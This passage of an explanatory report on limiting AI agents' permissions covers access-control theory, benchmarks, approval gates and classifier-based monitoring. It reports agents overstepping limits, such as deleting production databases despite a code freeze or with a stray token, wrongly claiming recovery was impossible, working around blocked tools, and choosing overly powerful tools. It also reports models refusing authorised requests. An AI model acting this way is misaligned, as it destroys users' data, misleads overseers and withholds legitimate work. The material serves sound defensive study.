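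Someone has to foresee a harmful sequence to forbid it, and an agent with three tools can make ten calls in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, not counting the different values it could give each tool. The shop could instead list the permitted sequences and refuse the rest, but the tighter the list, the closer the agent would come to ordinary scripted automation. A harmful sequence may also be spread over two agents or two conversations, and the engine will miss it unless its history covers both.

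### Whether a permission can leak

In all these examples, the agent's permissions stay the same, but some agents can change permissions by approving access requests, starting sub-agents or creating servers that come with their own keys. An organisation then needs to know whether some series of permitted changes could give an agent a permission it was never meant to have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that no general method can answer this question.

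They took an access matrix like Lampson's and added commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, and then performs one or more simple operations:

- adding or deleting a right
- creating or destroying a subject, such as a user or a running program
- creating or destroying an object, such as a file

A command can, for example, let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell of the matrix that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Owners can always give their rights away, so the safety test is useful only after the person running it has removed from the matrix everyone they trust not to do so.

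Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They showed how to build a permission system that imitates any such machine:

1. Each subject in the matrix stands for one square of the tape.
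2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on that square. If the machine is currently reading the square, another right records the machine's state.
3. Each command reproduces one of the machine's moves. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject and gives it the rights that represent a blank square.
4. One particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state.

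No algorithm can always determine whether that right would leak. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any Turing machine would reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

The theorem still allows a proof that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether a grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do that for every grammar, but the designers of a programming language can prove that their own grammar is unambiguous.

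Some restrictions also make whole classes of systems checkable. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide whether a right will leak. A command that creates a subject then can't give it rights in the same step, so the imitation of the Turing machine no longer works. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems were "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the analysis of this case had wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. They repaired the proof, and the main theorem still holds.

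Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states, though there may still be far too many to check in practice. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in which the time needed to check security grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*.

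The refund agent can't grant permissions or create principals, so an engineer can check it by reading its row in the matrix. A coding agent that starts sub-agents is harder to check, but a ceiling like CapScope's makes this manageable because it limits every sub-agent the agent starts.

Even a complete proof of safety would cover only how rights can change. Carl learned Amina's address without anyone's rights changing, so the shop's matrix could be safe in this sense and still allow the leak.

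### A theory of least autonomy

Parisel tries to measure how much harm a combination of permissions could allow. Least privilege covers what one principal can access. Parisel proposes extending it to "least autonomy", which also covers what an agent could bring about through other agents it can influence. The analysis takes place before the agents run, so that security staff can find combinations that need an approval gate or narrower permissions.

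It begins with a tree of the organisation's resources. The whole organisation is at the top, with divisions below it, then teams, then individual databases and queues. The "blast radius" of two actions, a and b, is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, counting the top of the tree as zero. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, which is higher for more sensitive resources. Two actions on resources in distant parts of the organisation therefore have a larger radius than two within one team.

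The shop could apply this formula to an agent that can read orders and send email. Suppose the order database has a multiplier of 1.75 and the mailbox a lower one, so the formula uses 1.75, the higher of the two. If orders belong to the sales division and the mailbox to communications, only the whole organisation contains both, so D is 0 and the radius is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If both belong to customer service, D is 1 and the radius is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. In a worked example, Parisel allows one agent a maximum radius of 0.5. Only the first case would exceed that limit, although the permissions are the same and a customer's data could leak just as easily in both.

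The next step is to map which agents can influence each other. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map includes only links whose potential reach meets a threshold that the organisation chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

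- No two actions in an agent's effective autonomy have a blast radius above the set maximum.
- The organisation has explicitly authorised every link on the map.
- No linked agents form a combination that the theory classes as potential collusion.

Agents can collude here without intending to. In Parisel's ten-agent worked example, one agent writes evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource to the first. Both agents stay well within the limit of 0.5, but the first can influence a decision about its own access. The theory also flags an agent that influences another agent whose access it controls, and linked agents whose combined reach covers areas the organisation wants to keep separate.

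Parisel proves two main results. The first is that blast radius behaves as a consistent measure of distance between resources:

d(x, y) ≤ max(d(x, z), d(z, y))

Each extra level in the tree divides the radius by four, while sensitivity can change it by a factor of two at most, so two resources in the same branch are always closer to each other than to anything outside it. Lowering the threshold for links, or adding agents to a group, can never remove a collusion warning. Security staff can therefore lower the threshold without hiding a problem they had already found, though they may get more false alarms.

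Neither result shows that a system with low scores causes less harm, and Parisel reports no trial on a real organisation. The theory also does not account for time, the order of actions or financial loss, so five $90 refunds would count the same as one. Parisel acknowledges another limitation: reading a database and deleting it have a blast radius of zero because both actions concern the same resource. The difference between reading and deleting was crucial in two of the best-documented accidents involving agents.

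### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its real data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had also been told not to proceed without human approval.

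The agent's permissions allowed the deletion. Replit used a single database for development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Replit's software did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as instructions to the model, including 11 warnings in capital letters.

Neither account describes an independent log of what happened. The explanation that the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty comes from the agent's own replies to Lemkin. Those replies are poor evidence, because the agent also wrongly told him that recovery was impossible. The rollback worked, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

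A risk tier might have helped if Lemkin had rated individual actions rather than the whole task. Building an app in a development tool sounds low-risk, but deleting a production database would belong in the highest tier of any sensible scheme. Even then, a tier that existed only in the agent's instructions would probably have failed, as the freeze did. A rule outside the model that blocked destructive commands on live data would have stopped the deletion.

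Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own production database. The company also announced a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

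### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes). Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, which was stored on that volume.

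PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said narrower tokens did exist, including some for a single project or environment, but acknowledged that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Abdelwahab does not describe a simple token that could only change domains. A token restricted to the staging environment should still have protected the production volume.

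Both accounts reproduce the exact request, including the volume's ID. The request shows what the caller asked Railway to delete, but the token alone could not show whether the caller was a person, a script or an agent. As in the Replit case, the reasons come from the agent's later explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

At first, the backups seemed to have gone too, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. A deletion can do a lot of damage before someone reverses it, which a tier based on reversibility could easily understate.

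Assigning the task a risk tier would not have prevented the deletion, because an organisation would rate routine work in staging as low-risk. A policy engine that checked only the agent's official tools would also have missed it, because the agent sent the deletion request from the command line with a token that nobody had meant to give it. An effective rule would have had to cover the token, commands run on the computer, or deletion requests at Railway.

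### A test folder that led to live files

A third case, from September 2026, is less well documented. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that an agent deleted about 48,000 live files while repairing software for analysing stock options. The agent had to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, and it treated them as ordinary folders. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and gives the time as 103 seconds, but describes the deletion as alleged.

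The agent evidently had permission to delete the files, since nothing stopped it. SC Media UK does not mention a log of the agent's actions. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files, and made the file history unrecoverable. Developers who discussed the case online criticised the lack of a remote backup.

A simple rule allowing the agent to delete anything inside the test folder would have permitted the command, because the links were in that folder. A person at an approval gate might also have approved it. A sandbox with no access to the live files would have prevented the damage even though nobody had noticed the links.

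Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion also made it less necessary to judge risk in advance. Its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and to backups. The shop could similarly hold approved refunds for a day before sending them to its payment provider. Twenty $90 refunds to new accounts might each look harmless, but staff would have a day to notice the pattern and cancel them.

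## What narrow permissions cost in completed work

Holding every refund for a day would catch some fraud, but it would also make every honest customer wait. People disagree about how much useful work such limits prevent. Some say tight permissions stop agents from finishing their tasks, so staff widen the permissions until they offer little protection. Others say most agents hold far more authority than they use, so an organisation could remove much of it without anyone noticing.

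The evidence of excess authority comes from real systems, though mostly not from AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for building and testing software). Its example of an agent is a coding assistant with an older type of GitHub token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

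The evidence of lost work comes from benchmarks, in which researchers run agents on prepared tasks under different restrictions. None of the experiments below measured how much work a real organisation lost after narrowing an agent's permissions.

Both sides could be right, since an agent may leave 99% of its permissions unused and still fail a task because it lacks the one permission it needs.

### Coding agents under tight restrictions

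*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agents had administrator rights, open internet access and permission to write to any file. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the agents to about 205 approved internet domains and a small set of writable folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out only when an action failed.

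All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level, but the balance varied widely:

| Model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |

The agents rarely gave up. On two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. Across the benchmark, most of the additional failures were runs that timed out or ended with a wrong answer.

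The strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 points, and the limits on internet and file access accounted for only 1.8. That is a small loss compared with the benefit of an internet allow-list, which makes it much harder for an agent to send data to an attacker.

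The losses were also predictable. Each task came with a reference solution, which the researchers replayed under the strictest policy. The agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 where the researchers had to write a new one. An organisation can run a similar check before it deploys an agent by having someone do the job by hand with only the proposed permissions. If a clerk can handle a week of a shop's refunds using the agent's three tools, the agent will probably complete almost as many refunds with those limits as without them.

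Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduced completed work but not whether they stopped any attacks. Judging whether the restrictions are worthwhile requires both measurements on the same system.

### A planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, took both measurements. Separation of duties is an old rule in accounting that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. Jing applied it to an agent that runs commands on a computer, by dividing the work among four roles:

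1. The planner drafts an action, either as an ordinary command or as a structured request that names the operation, the full file path and any other values.
2. The policy gate checks the draft against 17 rules, without using a language model. It allows the action, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, it denies the action.
3. The executor runs only approved actions. Each approval works once and includes a hash of the file to be run, so the executor can detect any change made after the approval.
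4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. Similarly, in the online shop, the model proposes a refund, the policy engine and a clerk approve it, the application pays it, and the head of customer service reads the audits.

Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. These were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. A disguised action might refer to a protected file by an unusual form of its path. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could have run.

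| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox produced the final drop in attacks and all the refusals of ordinary tasks. The 11.1% refusal rate represents six tasks out of 54, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing traces these refusals to the sandbox blocking writes to a temporary folder that the gate allowed. Making the gate and sandbox allow the same folders might therefore recover some of the lost work without weakening the rules.

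The zeros in the last column don't account for delays. Jing counted every request for a person's approval as if the action had gone ahead. This is a cautious way to count attacks because it assumes someone would approve them. But an ordinary task that waited an hour for a clerk's approval would also count as completed.

Jing also tested three language models with no gate, only an instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and completed 29 of 30 ordinary tasks, while GPT-6 Astra let through all 59 and completed all 30. The test again counted requests for approval as permission, so these figures overstate how badly the models would do if an attentive person answered the requests.

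The 7.7% is partly an estimate, because Jing simulated how the sandbox would respond. When Jing ran 94 of the commands in a real sandbox, 66 gave usable results, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is largely a coincidence, since the simulation had not predicted that any of the five would work. One of them deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented.

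The tests also exposed four faults that design reviews had missed. In an early version, an attacker could get a file approved and then change its contents, and in another, an approval could be reused. When eight programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 31% of their entries. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and Jing has no results from an organisation using the system for its daily work.

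### Leaving the choice of tool to the model

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, but the model still chooses among them. Parkinson and colleagues cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

Each scenario offered three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job alone. In one, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could submit the usual personnel form or skip the checks by editing the employee database directly. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the standard ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

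The 30% figure comes from tests in which the first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but did so in 35 after trying two standard tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios with and without the errors. Without them, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. The 30% figure therefore describes how models react when tools fail, not how often they overreach in normal use. The tools were also simulated, and the models were older than those Davidovich and colleagues tested.

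Real tools do break, though, so an organisation shouldn't rely on the model to avoid using a powerful tool. Suppose the shop's agent also had a tool for refunding many orders at once. If the ordinary refund tool timed out, some models would try the bulk one. The shop would lose little by removing the bulk tool, because the agent could try the ordinary one again. The standard tools in the benchmark all worked on the second call, so removing the powerful ones would not have made any task impossible.

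Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing more privilege than it needs. When Yang and colleagues tested such training on Qwen2.5-7B, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege works better. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority each task required. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, improving both safety and completed work.

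Models can also refuse work they have permission to do. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair were identical, but only one was authorised. Even when the models could see the user's permissions and the source of each document, they failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, such as personnel records.

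A perfect policy engine would block every unauthorised request in this test, but the models would still get only 63% of the pairs right, because an engine can't make a model act. Some of the lost work that people blame on tight permissions may be due to models failing to act. For example, if the refund agent refuses to open an order because it contains a home address, wider permissions won't help.

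### Putting a price on authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent should see what its authority costs and plan accordingly. Under "elastic least privilege", the agent permanently holds a small set of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner, and pays for them by the minute from a budget that gradually refills:

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

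The sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. The power of a permission, w, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and increases when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s increases as the agent approaches a dangerous combination: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. It is calculated as

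s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. With one of the three elements, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses the third, however much budget remains.

In one example, a coding agent that has read untrusted public comments must repair a program that won't build. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public repository adds a second element of the dangerous combination, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six minutes. The combined rate for those six minutes rises to 14 units a minute because this is a repeated request. The agent then returns both permissions, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

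In another example, a prompt injection makes an agent request access to one private repository after another. The price of access rises until the agent can't afford a ninth repository. The fixed ban on the dangerous combination, rather than the price, prevents the agent from publishing what it has read. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that visible prices add no guarantee of their own.

They did not test the full system. A short simulation produced both examples, using values and agent behaviour chosen to show how the scheme would work. Their later experiment with Vallati tested one part of it: whether a model chooses differently if each tool's description includes a power rating from 1 to 10. They compared this with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error before trying anything stronger. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the effect on completed work:

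| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without a powerful tool | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Power ratings | 19.1% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

With ratings alone, the agent often tried each standard tool once and then used a powerful one anyway, so the ratings mostly delayed the overreach. Adding the instruction prevented much more overreach, but the agent also finished fewer tasks.

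Other models responded differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after the temporary errors and finished only 19.9% of tasks. The instruction raised this to 32.0%, probably because it told the model to try again. Parkinson and colleagues did not test a budget or any enforced limit, so nobody yet knows whether agents would manage a budget sensibly.

### Temporary, standing and per-task access

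Organisations can already give agents temporary, limited extra authority. The main methods differ in how long the agent waits and how much work staff must do.

| Method | How it works | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary elevation | The agent requests extra access, which expires after a set time | A wait for approval, unless a rule grants the request automatically | Staff choose approvers and review requests that keep recurring |
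| Pre-approved limits | The agent acts freely inside a boundary and must ask to go outside it | None inside the boundary | Staff revise the boundary when the job changes |
| Credentials issued per task | A program predicts what each task needs and grants only that | Probably up to about a second per task | Staff maintain the list of permissions and the examples used to train the program |

Temporary elevation suits rare needs. An administrator can let an agent change a setting for an hour, after which the permission expires automatically. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories. A longer expiry time is less likely to interrupt a long task, but it gives an attacker more time.

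According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, the agent OpenCode allows everything inside the user's project by default, but asks before opening other folders or reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords. This avoids most interruptions, but an agent that goes wrong can damage anything in the project. When no user is present, OpenCode rejects every such request, so a task that needs another folder may fail. The study doesn't measure how many tasks fail.

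Per-task credentials fit a task most closely, but they depend on predicting what it will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this approach on 100 written requests from an imaginary company with 15 kinds of permission. Limits based on each department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure that granting every permission would create, with dangerous permissions weighted more heavily. Adding Noyan's task classifier, a small language model, raised the reduction to 84.4%.

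However, 23% of the tasks then lacked a permission they needed, far above Noyan's own target of under 10%. Missing permissions raise the exposure score rather than lower it, since an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of them at least one unnecessary permission, compared with 23% for the small model. The delays in the table are estimates that Noyan took from published speed tests of similar models.

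The timing of a check can matter as much as the rule. One of the combinations Noyan prohibits is reading uploaded files and making web requests. With the classifier switched off, applying the prohibitions before each task began blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks. The department held both permissions, so the rule removed one of them, even though none of the blocked tasks needed both. A policy engine that applied the rule only when the agent tried to use the second permission should avoid nearly all these refusals, though Noyan did not test one.

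Choosing between equally minimal sets of permissions adds to the upkeep. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, had more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions. On Google's services, 3.2% of tasks did.

The shop could combine all three methods. For lookups, it could use a credential that gives access only to a verified customer's orders, because it knows exactly what access lookups require. Its standing cap of $1,000 a day on refunds is a pre-approved limit. If refunds for the cracked kettles used up that cap, the head of customer service could raise it to $5,000 until midnight, enough for 62 refunds of $80. The cap would then return to $1,000 automatically.

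## Approving each action or watching and stepping in

Raising the refund cap until midnight takes one decision, whereas a clerk who approves every refund makes dozens a day. Those decisions are useful only if the clerk still reads each request.

The case for approval gates is that some harm happens too fast for anyone to react. PocketOS lost its production database in nine seconds. Someone watching the agent's screen could not have stopped the deletion, but a gate would have held it until Crane had time to ask which volume it concerned. Critics reply that people who see hundreds of requests stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. People also tend to accept what an automated system proposes even when they have evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The critics would rather let the agent work without asking while a person watches and interrupts when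 necessary.

### What experienced users do

Much of the evidence for watching and stepping in comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent, and see when users approved actions or interrupted. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only individual tool calls, of which it sampled 998,481. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, so a Claude model rated each call for risk and autonomy and judged whether a person was involved.

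Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of its actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops for any reason. Anthropic concludes that many experienced users still supervise the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

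The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because Anthropic doesn't report how many prevented harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had all the help they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and few people can watch a screen attentively for that long.

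Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% figure could mislead an organisation whose agents do work other than software engineering, because nearly half the calls came from that field, where developers can undo most edits. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does in almost every conversation. Even at the 0.8% rate, an agent that made 200 calls would take one or two irreversible actions.

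All the data came from Anthropic's own models, and the company couldn't see whether customers reviewed an agent's work later or whether some calls were only tests. It still advises policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action, which it says would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run without interruption, but studies of reviewers give its objection some support.

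### How well people review requests

Anthropic later hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

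Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. They worked in a test environment where none of the code was theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer guarding a company's database. The study is good evidence that reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate, but weaker evidence of how often they fail in real work.

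Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, in a day of emails and travel. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

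| How the decisions were made | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved or denied every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person set four standing rules beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. A better model could not have improved that result, because the errors were the participants' own. The standing rules let participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about.

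Nobody in Yan's study saw more than 18 requests, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, which Yan counted as overreach because the task didn't include it, and no real money was at stake. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between the first two rows is more reliable. Even so, a request that looks helpful is hard to recognise as unauthorised, and a clerk who sees a polite, well-argued proposal for a refund has the same difficulty.

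Poorly written approval requests are harder to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

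Adding more gates can therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can have a worse outcome than one that refers five, because human attention is limited. A clerk with two hours a day for approvals can spend two minutes on each of 60 refunds. With 600 refunds, the clerk has 12 seconds for each, too little to read the complaint and study a photograph. Attackers could exploit this limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind, which anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

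### Letting a classifier answer most requests

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a model that judges whether each proposed action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user wanted. Users had been accepting 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some had turned the prompts off altogether. Auto mode handles an action as follows:

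1. It allows file reads, searches and anything else that a narrow rule of the user's permits.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is "block", it considers the action again with written reasoning.
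4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because prompt injections usually arrive there. The drawback is that if an agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

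Anthropic's first published tests measured both kinds of error:

| Test set | Error counted | After the quick answer | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowing the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Allowing the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

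The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

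In results Anthropic published in August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of testers. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved and missed six that a tester had caught. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans that month. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as automated runs, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In February's study, new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

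Other evidence in the August announcement is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models.

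An independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When an agent proposed an action outside the permitted scope, Claude Code's automatic checker approved it in 13 of 24 cases (54%), Qwen Code's in 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's in 78 of 84 (93%).

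Most of the actions broke rules that nobody had told the checkers. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the checkers review the same actions again. The share of out-of-scope actions they approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model had not reliably helped.

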